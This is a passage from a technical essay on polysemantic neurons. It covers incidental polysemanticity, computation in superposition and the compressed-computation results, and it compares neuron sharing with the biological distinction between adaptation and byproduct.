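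1 − ‖wᵢ‖² ≈ λ‖wᵢ‖₁/‖wᵢ‖²

Substituting this into the formula for θ gives θ ≈ ‖wᵢ‖²/‖wᵢ‖₁, the sum of the squared weights divided by the sum of their absolute values. θ always lies between the smallest and largest weight sizes, so some weights grow and others shrink unless all the remaining weights have the same size. For weights drawn from a normal distribution, θ is about 1.25 standard deviations, so about 79% of an encoding's weights begin to shrink as soon as its length has settled.

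In an encoding with weights of 0.80, 0.53 and 0.27, the threshold for growth is about 1/1.60 = 0.62, so the largest weight grows and the other two shrink, the smallest fastest. Once the smallest reaches zero, the threshold lies between the remaining two, so the middle weight also shrinks to zero. The largest weight settles slightly below 1, where the feature benefit and the penalty balance.

The same equations give the speed of this process. Adding up the changes of the m′ weights that are still nonzero, with the squared length close to 1, gives

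d‖wᵢ‖₁/dt ≈ λ(‖wᵢ‖₁² − m′)

If the weights were all equal, ‖wᵢ‖₁² would equal m′ and nothing would change. For unequal weights it is smaller than m′, and if the distribution of the surviving weights keeps roughly the same shape, it stays a fixed fraction of m′. The L1 norm then falls at a speed proportional to λ‖wᵢ‖₁², so it declines as 1/(λt), up to a constant. The number of nonzero weights is roughly the square of the L1 norm, so it declines as 1/(λt)² and reaches 1 at a time of order 1/λ.

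Lecomte and colleagues simulated encodings without interference, using 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001, to compare them with this prediction. With all unknown constants set to 1, the prediction for those values is:

| Training time t | L1 norm of an encoding | Neurons with a nonzero weight |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 300 | About 300 | About 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
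| 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

Most neurons drop out of the competition early, and eliminating the last few takes most of the time. Without interference, a weaker penalty slows the competition but doesn't change which neuron wins.

### Benign and malign collisions

In a wide layer, interference is weak at the start because random encodings are nearly perpendicular, so each overlap is small. By a rough calculation with n features and m neurons, if every encoding starts with a squared length of ½, the interference on it is about n/(2m) times as strong as the feature benefit. That is 3% with 16 neurons per feature but half with only one, so interference isn't negligible in the narrowest layers. Whatever its initial strength, interference acts on many neurons at once and pushes overlapping encodings apart exponentially fast, long before the penalty has removed most of their weights.

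It becomes important late in training, when only one neuron k has a nonzero weight in both encodings wᵢ and wⱼ. Their inner product is then wᵢₖwⱼₖ, and what happens depends on its sign.

If the weights have opposite signs, their product is negative and the output ReLU sets it to zero. Neither feature interferes with the other, so no force separates them. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision.

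If the weights have the same sign, the collision is malign. Feature i then produces a false output for feature j and vice versa. This interference shrinks wᵢₖ at a speed of |wᵢₖ|wⱼₖ² and wⱼₖ at a speed of |wⱼₖ|wᵢₖ², so the smaller weight shrinks faster. For weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the speeds are 0.096 and 0.144. One or both weights soon reach zero, and a feature that loses neuron k has to rely on another neuron where it still has some weight. Malign collisions therefore separate the features, and only benign collisions leave the neuron polysemantic.

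This makes it possible to estimate how many there will be. Two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and the two weights have opposite signs half of the time. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of benign collisions is

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × ½ ≈ n²/(4m)

The square makes collisions more common than one might guess. Likewise, with 365 possible birthdays, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two of them share one.

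The estimate assumes that a feature ends up on the neuron where its largest weight started. Lecomte and colleagues proved their result about the decline of the L1 norm only for encodings without interference, and they say they can't yet make confident theoretical claims about all three forces together. For example, a malign collision can eliminate the neuron that starts ahead. They think that neuron is still the most likely to end up with the feature, and they suggest that a very small λ may be easier to analyse, because interference would then finish acting before the penalty had much effect.

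### How many neurons end up shared

To check the estimate, Lecomte and colleagues trained the network with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the predicted trend, and the constant ¼ was fairly accurate. It was clear which neurons were polysemantic because all the trained weights were either 0 or close to 1 or −1, as Lecomte explained in a comment on the post.

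For 256 features the formula gives the following numbers. The last row lies outside the range of the experiment.

| Neurons m | Expected polysemantic neurons | Share of all neurons | Idle neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% | 64 |
| 512 | 32 | 6% | 288 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% | 784 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% | 3,844 |
| 16,384 | 1 | 0.006% | 16,129 |

The formula's success at m = 256 is a little surprising, because it counts pairs of features, and in such a narrow layer three or more features often start on the same neuron. If all features stayed where their largest weights started, only about 40 neurons would hold features of both signs. But malign collisions send some features elsewhere. If the 256 features end up scattered at random over the 512 available places (each neuron has two), each place is occupied with probability ½, and both places on a neuron with probability about ¼, which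 again gives 64 neurons.

The table also shows that widening the layer reduces sharing slowly. One neuron per feature would be enough to store each feature separately, but the layer needs about n²/4 neurons before the expected number of polysemantic neurons falls below one. That is 64 neurons per feature in this case. For 10,000 features, the layer would need 25 million neurons.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves conditions under which a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary) recovers the features in its data. This proof also involves a square, because it assumes at least n² neurons for n features. With that many neurons, each feature very probably starts with its own neuron that is strongly aligned with it and only weakly aligned with the others, and training can then sharpen this alignment.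 The parallel is only partial, because n² neurons are enough for this proof but fewer might also work.

The formula also implies that, in a layer with at least as many neurons as features, at most about a quarter of the neurons should be polysemantic. None of them can hold more than two features, because three features on one axis would include two with the same sign. A layer in which most neurons respond to several unrelated things would need another explanation, at least for most of its neurons.

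### Features that occur together

In the discussion under *Incidental polysemanticity*, a reader objected that the result probably depends on the training data, in which no two features ever occur together. The reader predicted that if each feature appeared independently, with a probability not too small, polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero with enough training. Lecomte replied that the assumption is fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. He expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time, but agreed that it would be good to measure the effect. The reader found this plausible but still wished the model had a setting for how often features co-occur.

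If each feature is present with probability p, two features that share a neuron with opposite signs have an expected squared error of 2p², as in the earlier example of an antipodal pair. In a layer with capacity pressure, that error was worth accepting because the alternative was to drop a feature. Here, one of the features could use an idle neuron instead, which would reduce the error to zero. A collision that would otherwise be benign therefore raises the loss once features co-occur.

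Training may still fail to undo a collision. If the collision is complete and feature j begins to move to an idle neuron with a small weight δ, the expected reconstruction error falls by about 2p²δ² and the expected L1 penalty rises by about λpδ. For very small δ the penalty increase is larger, so gradient descent pushes the weight back to zero. The move lowers the loss only when δ exceeds roughly λ/(2p), which is 0.0005 for λ = 0.00001 and p = 0.01. Ordinary training noise could easily carry a weight that far. If p is below λ/2, no weight up to 1 is large enough, and the collision is permanent.

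So the reader is probably right about features that co-occur often relative to the strength of the penalty, and Lecomte is probably right about features that almost never co-occur. For features in between, the network could get stuck with a higher loss than necessary, as the post also mentions. This calculation covers only a single pair of features, and a trained network with many features per input may behave differently.

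### Where the privileged basis comes from

The reader also asked why the model needs an L1 penalty at all, since a benign collision adds no error and should persist without one. The reader expected removing the penalty to increase polysemanticity, with every neuron responding to many features.

Lecomte agreed in the sense that, without the penalty, every neuron would have a nonzero weight for every feature. But the layer would then have no privileged basis, and he thought it unclear whether to call it polysemantic. In his view, asking how many features a neuron represents is meaningful only with the penalty.

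The penalty causes the overlap between features as well as their alignment with neurons. In a wide layer, two random encodings start almost perpendicular. For m = 4,096 and encodings of length 1, a typical inner product is about 0.016 in size, which puts the angle within one degree of 90. Without the penalty, the encodings would stay close to perpendicular, because interference removes the positive overlaps and feature benefit only lengthens the encodings, which doesn't change the angles between them. The penalty leaves each encoding only one neuron, and this turns a few of the nearly perpendicular pairs into exactly opposite ones.

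This limits how widely the result applies, because few modern networks are trained with an L1 penalty on their activations. *Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges this and suggests looking for winner-take-all dynamics that come from nonlinear activation functions or layer normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size).

According to *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, incidental polysemanticity can arise from neural noise as well as from regularisation. Not every kind of noise could do this in a linear hidden layer, though. If the noise on each neuron is independent, normally distributed and equally strong, its distribution is the same after any rotation, so it can't favour encodings that lie along a neuron's axis.

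Breaking the symmetry is not enough either. Dropout treats the neurons as special, but it favours spreading a feature out, because a feature spread evenly over 100 neurons loses only 1% of its strength when one of them is switched off. Noise produces a winner-take-all dynamic only if it damages a concentrated encoding less than a spread-out one. Normally distributed noise can do this if the hidden neurons have a ReLU, because the ReLU blocks the noise in any neuron whose input is well below zero, and the network can then reduce the damage by keeping most neurons off.

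### A nonlinearity on the hidden neurons

In another comment, Katta pointed out that the model's hidden layer is linear. Katta understood from the toy-model paper that neurons in a layer with a privileged basis are monosemantic by default, and that superposition makes them polysemantic when features are sparse enough. Katta suggested it would be more principled to show the effect in a layer with more neurons than features and a nonlinearity on those neurons. Lecomte agreed with this reading and answered that the L1 penalty was strong enough to align the encodings with the neurons completely.

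The collisions would not survive if the hidden neurons had a ReLU. As in the toy model with a hidden ReLU, the feature with the negative weight would disappear. The reconstruction error would provide no gradient to change that weight, because the ReLU is flat below zero.

With a hidden ReLU, a feature therefore has to use a neuron where its weight is positive. If two features have positive weights on the same neuron, the collision is malign and interference separates them. The benign collisions behind the n²/(4m) estimate don't occur in such a layer.

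The well-known polysemantic neurons come from this kind of layer. InceptionV1 uses ReLUs, and its unit 55 responds to both cats and cars with positive activations, since a procedure that only raised its activation produced images of both. In a benign collision, one feature raises the activation and the other lowers it, so images that maximise the activation would show only the first feature. The neuron would look monosemantic unless someone also checked its lowest activations. The linear model shows one way neurons can become polysemantic, but it doesn't reproduce the cases people wanted to explain.

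Lecomte and colleagues mention another kind of benign sharing that could work with positive activations. Two features that never occur in the same context can share a neuron if the network uses the context to tell them apart. For example, suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 for dogs and for airplanes, neuron B is active for photos of animals, and neuron C is active for photos of the sky. The next layer can compute ReLU(A + B − 1) for dogs and ReLU(A + C − 1) for airplanes, and both outputs are correct as long as the contexts stay separate. The post refers to a possible toy model of this, but its experiment and formula cover only pairs of features with opposite signs.

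### The same shape as superposition

A benign collision is an antipodal pair, which networks also learn when they have fewer dimensions than features. The ReLU network in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, for example, formed such pairs when it had 6 to 10 dimensions for its 12 features. With or without room for every feature, the inner product between the two encodings is close to −1, and the output ReLU removes the interference in the same way.

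Sharing forced by a lack of room differs from incidental sharing in how the rest of the layer is used. A network with 6 dimensions must put two features in every dimension to keep all 12. In Lecomte and colleagues' experiment with 256 neurons, about 64 neurons should hold two features each, 128 should hold one, and 64 should be idle. With 4,096 neurons, about 4 should hold two features and more than 3,800 should be idle. This comparison is much harder in networks whose features aren't known in advance, because the number of features is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues conclude that polysemantic responses alone don't show where the mixing comes from, and that incidental polysemanticity is an established mechanism in stylised settings.

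## Do neurons also share features when they compute?

Most of the networks in the last two sections only store features. Layers in real networks also compute new features from old ones, such as "dog" from "snout" and "fur". Storing features doesn't require a nonlinearity in the hidden layer, but computing "snout and fur" does, because no weighted sum of two on/off values x₁ and x₂, even with a constant added, equals 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

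A layer can have enough dimensions to store its inputs but fewer neurons than functions to compute. If it computes them all anyway, with each neuron contributing to several functions, researchers call this computation in superposition.

### The absolute-value network

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces this by having a network compute the absolute value of each feature. Two neurons are enough for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network was

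h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

where features that are present take random values between −1 and 1. With three features and six neurons, training found the obvious solution, which uses one neuron for each sign of each feature.

They then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features at two neurons each. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before. When each feature was present in 30% of inputs, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic and represented the less important features, and at 0.1%, all 40 were highly polysemantic. The features after the twentieth make up only about 1% of the total importance, so dropping them barely raises the loss. That is probably why sharing became widespread only when features were very rare.

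Elhage and colleagues also worked out how some of the shared neurons operate. One type reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and writes to A's output with weight ½ and to B's with weight 2. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds a correct 1 to A's output and an incorrect 4 to B's. If B is −1, the activation is ½, which adds a correct 1 to B's output and an incorrect ¼ to A's. A therefore interferes with B's output much more than B interferes with A's. Another neuron corrects the larger error. It responds to A and has a strongly negative weight to B's output, which pushes that output below zero, and the final ReLU then sets it to zero.

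Many neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from that feature, so anyone who looked only at the top examples would call them monosemantic. Researchers have reported the same pattern in language models.

### What shared neurons can compute in principle

This network was built with too few neurons to give each of its 100 features its own pair, which would take 200. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) examines how far such sharing could go in theory. It studies a layer that has to compute the AND of every pair of m on/off inputs, of which only a few are on at once. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 inputs would take 499,500 neurons.

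In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two of the inputs it reads are on. A readout computes whether inputs j and k are both on by averaging the neurons that read both. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads any given input with probability 0.05. Each neuron then reads about 50 inputs and is used in the readouts for over 1,200 pairs, and about 25 neurons read both inputs in any given pair. If only j and k are on, all 25 neurons output 1, so the average is 1. If j and some third input are on but k is off, only the roughly 5% of the 25 that also read the third input are active, so the readout is about 0.05 instead of 0. The random choice of inputs makes the error much larger for a few combinations, and the proof needs more neurons to rule these out.

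Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons can keep the error below ε for every pair and every allowed input. If the inputs themselves arrive in superposition, the layer needs about √m/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors. Both results assume on/off features, a fixed limit on how many are on, and a very large m. As Shi and colleagues point out, (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. One neuron per pair would take 500 billion. An error limit of 0.1 raises the 25 billion to 2.5 trillion, so at this size, ignoring unknown constants, the guarantee requires more neurons than using one per pair. The theorem describes how the number of neurons grows with m but gives no practical estimate for layers of ordinary size.

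Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights and no biases already makes every AND readable. The readout adds the neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the others. Simplifying the weights to 1 and −1 shows why this works:

| Weights on the two inputs | Readout | Activation, only first input on | Activation, only second input on | Activation, both on |
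|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Add | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1, −1 | Add | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | Subtract | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | Subtract | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Dividing the total by 2 gives the AND, and interference from other inputs averages out over many neurons. Every neuron in such a layer responds to about half of the inputs before any training. Hänni and colleagues take this as some evidence that trained networks could use constructions like theirs. They also warn that, for the same reason, a probe (a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations) can find a feature that the network never uses.

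### A limit on computing

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a lower bound on the number of neurons in a network that can compute any task in a large family when only its parameters are changed. One such family is all the ways to reorder a list of on/off features. There are 1,000! ways to reorder 1,000 features, so the parameters need at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits, to specify one of them. At 8 bits per parameter, that is about 1,066 parameters, or roughly a square weight matrix for 33 neurons.

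In general, computing m′ features takes on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons. A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features, whereas it can store a number that grows exponentially with n. The same bound applies to computing a list of m′ ANDs of chosen pairs. It holds for any activation function, even if the network is wrong on a fixed share of inputs below half. It assumes that the outputs come in a specified order, and the version for neurons also assumes square weight matrices and a constant number of bits per parameter.

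Hänni and colleagues' construction needs fewer neurons than this but doesn't contradict it. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the parameters don't have to encode which task was chosen. The readouts that pick out individual pairs also don't count as neurons.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to their bound when at most two inputs are on. If each input appears in only a few ANDs, they assign each AND a random set of neurons, called its code, and connect both of the AND's inputs to every neuron in the set. Each of these neurons computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The codes overlap, which causes small errors, so the next step averages over each code to remove these errors. The number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of inputs that are on at once, so the construction depends heavily on sparsity.

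These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that gradient descent would find them. Training can produce a different solution even on the same task. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the circuits that a trained one-layer network uses for the all-pairs problem as dense, while each neuron in the proof reads only a small random share of the inputs.

### The compressed-computation dispute

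The most closely studied attempt to get computation in superposition from training began as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). The network had to compute ReLU(x) for 100 sparse features with 50 neurons. A naive solution gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the rest. When a feature is present, its value is a random number between −1 and 1, so ignoring it gives an average squared error of 1/6. With half the features ignored, the average over all features is 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They suspected that it depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, and that the two might be subtly different.

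Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the architecture. The network first embedded the 100 features along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The neurons read from this stream and added their outputs to it, and the network then projected the result back onto the same directions. Random directions are only nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions their inner products are typically about 0.03 in size, so each output also picked up about 3% of every other feature. The full target was x + ReLU(x), and the residual stream supplied the x with this contamination. To reach the target, the neurons therefore had to produce

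y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix of the small unwanted overlaps, with the signs reversed. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the original network is mathematically equivalent to a plain one-layer network trained on this target.

When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. When they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M, its loss immediately returned to the naive level, so M did more than help training find a better solution. With a random M, the loss fell as the typical size of M's entries increased to about 0.03, then rose again. The directions the neurons read from and wrote to lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M was strongest.

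This is strong evidence that the mixing term caused the advantage, but the explanation is incomplete. The naive loss of 0.083 applies only to the target without mixing, so it isn't a fair baseline for networks trained with mixing. Weights calculated from M alone beat the naive loss and reproduced the general shape of the curve, but did not reach the trained network's loss. Shi and colleagues also note that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

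Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so the target was ReLU(x). Under squared error, their network learned half the features almost perfectly and ignored the others, as Bhagat and colleagues had found. When they replaced the square of each error with its fourth power, the network computed all 100 features about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than the naive solution's fourth-power loss. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the errors evenly across features.

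A short calculation suggests why squared error doesn't lead to sharing in this network. Suppose one feature is present at a time, with value 1. The network's 100 outputs for each of the 100 cases form a table, which would be the identity matrix if the network were perfect. But the outputs are weighted sums of only 50 neurons, so the table has rank at most 50, and every such matrix has a total squared error of at least 50 relative to the identity. The naive solution gets 50 features right and misses 50, so it already achieves this minimum, and sharing can at best match it. When a positive and a negative feature occur together, shared neurons make additional errors that dedicated neurons avoid, which probably makes the naive solution better overall. This limit doesn't apply to the networks of Elhage and colleagues, because their outputs pass through a final ReLU.

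When errors are raised to the fourth power, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 16 errors of ½, so many small errors are better than a few large ones. The network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim returns about 81% of each feature's value. By the same calculation, its total squared error is at least 69 when features occur one at a time, compared with 50 for the naive solution. Sharing therefore lowered the loss this network was trained on but raised its squared error. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which depends on the probability given to the correct next word, so neither result carries over to them directly.

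Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found how the shared solution works. Each feature has large positive weights on 5 to 7 neurons, called its codeword, and small negative weights on the others. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When they moved one feature's activations onto the codeword neurons of another feature whose codeword had the same length, the network output the second feature most strongly in every case. This shows that the feature the network outputs is determined by which neurons are active.

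Replacing the trained weights with a much simpler version raised the loss to only 1.13 times that of the trained network. The simpler version used one value for all weights inside codewords, one for all weights outside them, and an output matrix calculated from these up to a scale factor. An invented code, with five neurons per feature and as little overlap as possible, did about as well, at 1.12 times. So it seems to matter little which features share a neuron, as long as the overlaps stay small. Features share neurons because the network has too few of them, but chance could still decide which features are grouped together.

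### Sharing when neurons are plentiful

All these trained networks had fewer neurons than they would need for one function each. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found sharing in a network with neurons to spare. It had 16 on/off inputs, 16 hidden ReLU neurons and one output. It had to decide whether a formula was true, such as

(x₃ and x₁₁) or (x₉ and x₁₃) or (x₂ and x₆) or …

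with eight clauses in total and each input in exactly one of them. Eight neurons could each have computed one clause, leaving eight unused. The researchers trained the network on 30,000 examples, half of them true, with two to six inputs on in each.

The trained network used overlapping codes instead. Both inputs of the clause (x₃ and x₁₁) had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and both inputs of (x₉ and x₁₃) had them on neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. Each neuron has a negative bias, so it responds strongly only when both inputs of a clause are on. Neuron 4 responded to four clauses.

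The overlap causes errors. If x₃ and x₄ are on, no clause is true, but their codes share neurons 0 and 4, which therefore give some evidence that the formula is true. Neuron 3 counteracts this. It has positive weights on x₃ and x₄ and a negative weight to the output, so it lowers the output for this input. Its weights on x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs, so it interferes much less when the clause containing those two variables is true.

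These neurons resemble well-known polysemantic neurons more closely than the collisions in a linear layer with spare neurons do. They have a ReLU, respond positively to several things, and were trained without an L1 penalty. The layer has 16 neurons for eight clauses, so it isn't in superposition by the definition used here. Why did the clauses still end up sharing neurons?

**Initialization.** Adler and colleagues think codes overlap because there are many more solutions with overlap than without, so gradient descent is more likely to end in an overlapping solution and get stuck there. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more evidence. Counting supports the premise. If no neuron may serve two clauses, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to assign the 16 neurons to the eight clauses. If every clause may use any set of neurons, there are about 3 × 10³⁸. However, many of these assignments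 would not compute the formula, and the number of solutions doesn't determine which ones training reaches.

Random initial weights also produce some sharing before training begins. A neuron starts with positive weights on both inputs of a given clause with probability ¼. On average, this holds for two of the eight clauses, and 63% of neurons have at least two such clauses. If training simply strengthened these initial weights, most neurons would become polysemantic.

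**Redundancy.** Another of their experiments shows that training does more than this. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on formulas with four clauses of four inputs each. About half of the neurons had positive weights to the output. If the signs of the input weights were random, about two of these neurons would have positive weights on all four inputs of a given clause, but the trained networks had 14. Each clause could have had eight of these neurons to itself, but training assigned more to every clause, so the codes overlapped.

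Large codes, which use several neurons for each clause, could be useful in themselves. Each additional neuron raises the output when its clause is true, and the training loss keeps falling as correct answers become more confident. A large code also makes any one overlapping neuron matter less. If each clause in the 16-neuron network uses about five neurons, the eight clauses would need 40 neurons without sharing, so each neuron has to serve 2.5 clauses on average. The network would have enough neurons to give each clause its own, but not five of its own, so sharing would lower the loss after all.

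When Adler and colleagues added more clauses, each clause got fewer neurons. Errors began to appear when the average fell below about two neurons per clause, which happened when there were roughly as many clauses as neurons. This fits the idea that the networks used spare neurons for redundancy and lost it as the layer filled. It doesn't establish that the redundancy lowered the loss, because training might also strengthen many neurons at once when nothing prevents it.

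The task only requires the network to output whether any clause is true, not which one. The four clauses that activate neuron 4 are therefore evidence for the same answer, so one could describe the neuron as a partial detector of "the formula is true" instead of a neuron with four unrelated meanings. A network with a separate output for each clause would have to tell them apart, as the compressed-computation network does with its 100 features, and confusing two clauses would hurt its performance more. But sharing neurons between clauses also caused problems in the 16-neuron network, because training often included false inputs that contained half of each of two clauses, and neurons like neuron 3 had to correct for them.

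## What would make polysemanticity an adaptation rather than a byproduct?

A neuron that holds two unrelated features can look the same whether the network was short of neurons or the features ended up there by chance. Biologists face a similar problem when they try to tell adaptations from byproducts. An adaptation exists because it helped earlier organisms survive and reproduce, while a byproduct exists for some other reason, although it may have become useful since.

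### The spandrels of San Marco

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, criticised biologists who explain almost every trait as a direct product of natural selection. The title refers to St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, whose central dome rests on rounded arches. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces left where two arches meet. A dome on rounded arches always has them, and the mosaicists used them because they were there. Each of the four spandrels under the dome has a mosaic with an evangelist at the top and a man pouring water from a pitcher in the narrow part below. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor could wrongly conclude that the architects made the spaces for them.

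Gould and Lewontin thought biologists made this mistake by dividing an organism into traits and looking for the purpose of each. If one purpose turned out to be wrong, they looked for another without doubting that there was one. In one example, a biologist named Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates much less after the eggs were laid. Barash argued that a male has more reason to worry about rivals before then. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have recognised the dummy. Barash could have checked by showing a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid.

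Olah and colleagues infer that InceptionV1 mixes its car feature with dog features to save neurons. The same objection applies to this inference, because the mixing would look the same if it had no benefit.

Gould and Lewontin listed five alternatives to direct adaptation:

| Alternative | Example |
|---|---|
| Chance (genetic drift) | A gene variant spreads because its carriers happened to leave more offspring |
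| Side effect of selection for something else | Some mites, flies and beetles breed as larvae because fast breeding pays off, and their juvenile form comes with the speed |
| Selection without better adaptation, or the reverse | A mutation that doubles the number of eggs spreads even if the extra young die. Corals suit the current they live in because it shapes them as they grow |
| Several equally good solutions | Land snails on windy coasts in the Bahamas develop white, thick, squat shells through 12 combinations of growth pathways |
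| Later use of an existing structure | Spandrels. If blushing turns out to attract mates, that won't explain why blood is red |

Genetic drift can outweigh selection. By their formula, a new mutation that raises fitness by 1% has only a 2% chance of spreading through the population, and harmful variants often spread when the population is small.

They also separated a trait's current use from the reason it arose. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to get up from the ground, but that use wouldn't explain why they were tiny. Its ancestors had longer ones, and the front legs probably shrank as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs.

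### A test for trained networks

In training, the gradient plays the role of natural selection. We can therefore call a trait of a trained network an adaptation to the loss if training increased the trait because, at each step, slightly more of it lowered the loss.

Whether polysemanticity is an adaptation depends on how it arose. Whether it helps now is a separate question, which researchers can study by removing it from the finished network and measuring the loss. Suppose two features come to share a neuron by chance in the network of Lecomte and colleagues, leaving another neuron idle. If training then continues on data with a new feature, that feature may take the idle neuron. The sharing is now useful, even though it arose by chance, because separating the two old features would leave the new one without a neuron of its own.

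In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra describes neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but preventing them from forming during training improves the classifier. She suggests that they may be vestigial, meaning that they developed early and no longer matter.

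### Superposition under the test

In superposition, features overlap because dropping a feature would raise the loss more than the interference does. It's less obvious that the overlap itself is the adaptation. When features are independent, overlap never lowers the loss by itself. Storing an extra feature does, and a full layer can't store one without overlap. One could argue that the overlap is a byproduct of storing many features.

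A small example helps here. Take the earlier case of two features in one dimension, each present with probability p, and store them with weights 1 and −a and no biases. If the weight of feature 1 stays fixed, gradient descent changes a (up to a constant factor) by

da/dt = 4p(1 − p)a(1 − a²) − 2p²a

The positive term is the benefit of storing feature 2 and comes from inputs in which feature 2 appears alone. The negative term is the interference and comes from inputs with both features. At p = 0.05 and a small a, the benefit is 0.19a and the interference is 0.005a. The weight therefore grows to about 0.99, because storing feature 2 in an occupied dimension lowers the loss.

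Whether polysemanticity is an adaptation depends on how we describe the trait. Storing a feature in an occupied dimension is an adaptation, while the overlap considered alone is a side effect of it. Gould and Lewontin warned against splitting traits this way. Biologists who treated the human chin as a separate trait, when it results from two growth fields in the jaw, got its evolutionary origin backwards. In a full layer, storing the extra feature and overlapping with an old one are the same event, so it seems reasonable to call the whole an adaptation.

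This doesn't make every detail of the arrangement an adaptation. If many pairings of features give the same loss, the initial weights determine which features are paired, just as history determined which pathway each population of snails took.

### The incidental model under the test

The incidental model has three parts, and they don't all get the same answer.

The L1 penalty concentrates each feature on one neuron by supplying the gradient that removes the feature's other weights. The concentration is therefore an adaptation to the full training loss, but not to the task, because a feature spread over many neurons could be reconstructed just as well. Similarly, selection favours a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays, even though the animal is no better at living.

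In a benign collision, two features end up on the same neuron by chance, and neither feature's gradient depends on the other. If a neuron represents both dogs and airplanes, for example, the dog feature would most likely still have ended up on that neuron without airplanes in the training data. The features therefore don't share the neuron because sharing is beneficial.

The sharing then persists because no force opposes it (*Incidental polysemanticity*). If the two features sometimes occur together, the sharing is slightly harmful, but the L1 penalty can still maintain it.

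### Drift or spandrel?

Incidental polysemanticity looks more like genetic drift than like a spandrel. Every dome on rounded arches has spandrels, but dogs and airplanes didn't have to share a neuron, and with other initial weights they probably wouldn't. The closest match is the founder effect, a form of drift in which a few immigrants start a new population and its later genes depend heavily on the ones they happened to carry. Chance likewise enters the model once, in the initial weights, and training amplifies it. Once training has settled two features on the same neuron, they stay there, whereas ordinary drift continues in every generation.

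The regularity of neuron sharing doesn't rule out drift, because the amount of drift is also predictable. Lecomte and colleagues' formula predicts how many neurons end up shared, and anyone who repeats the training should get a similar number. Similarly, *Evolution as Explanation* (Kim, 2022) gives the rate of drift as 1/(2N) per generation in an idealised population of N individuals with two copies of each gene. But the formula doesn't predict which features collide, just as the rate of drift doesn't predict which variants spread.

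Polysemanticity from a rotated basis is closer to a spandrel, because designers choose layers without a privileged basis for other reasons and the mixing of features comes with them. In such a layer, almost any set of perpendicular feature directions gives neurons that mix features. The analogy is imperfect because the feature directions could happen to line up with the neurons, whereas a dome on arches must have spandrels. It's also doubtful that a polysemantic neuron in such a layer is a trait at all, because the axes are arbitrary.

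In the network that Adler and colleagues trained, which had 16 neurons for eight clauses, the sharing of neurons between clauses may be a side effect. If redundancy lowered the loss, the gradient favoured redundancy and the sharing came with it. If it didn't, the sharing was a byproduct of the initial weights and the dynamics of training.

### How far the comparison holds

Gradient descent updates a single network along a single path. There is no population of competing networks, and no network has offspring that inherit its traits, so it is unclear whether the test for adaptation still makes sense.

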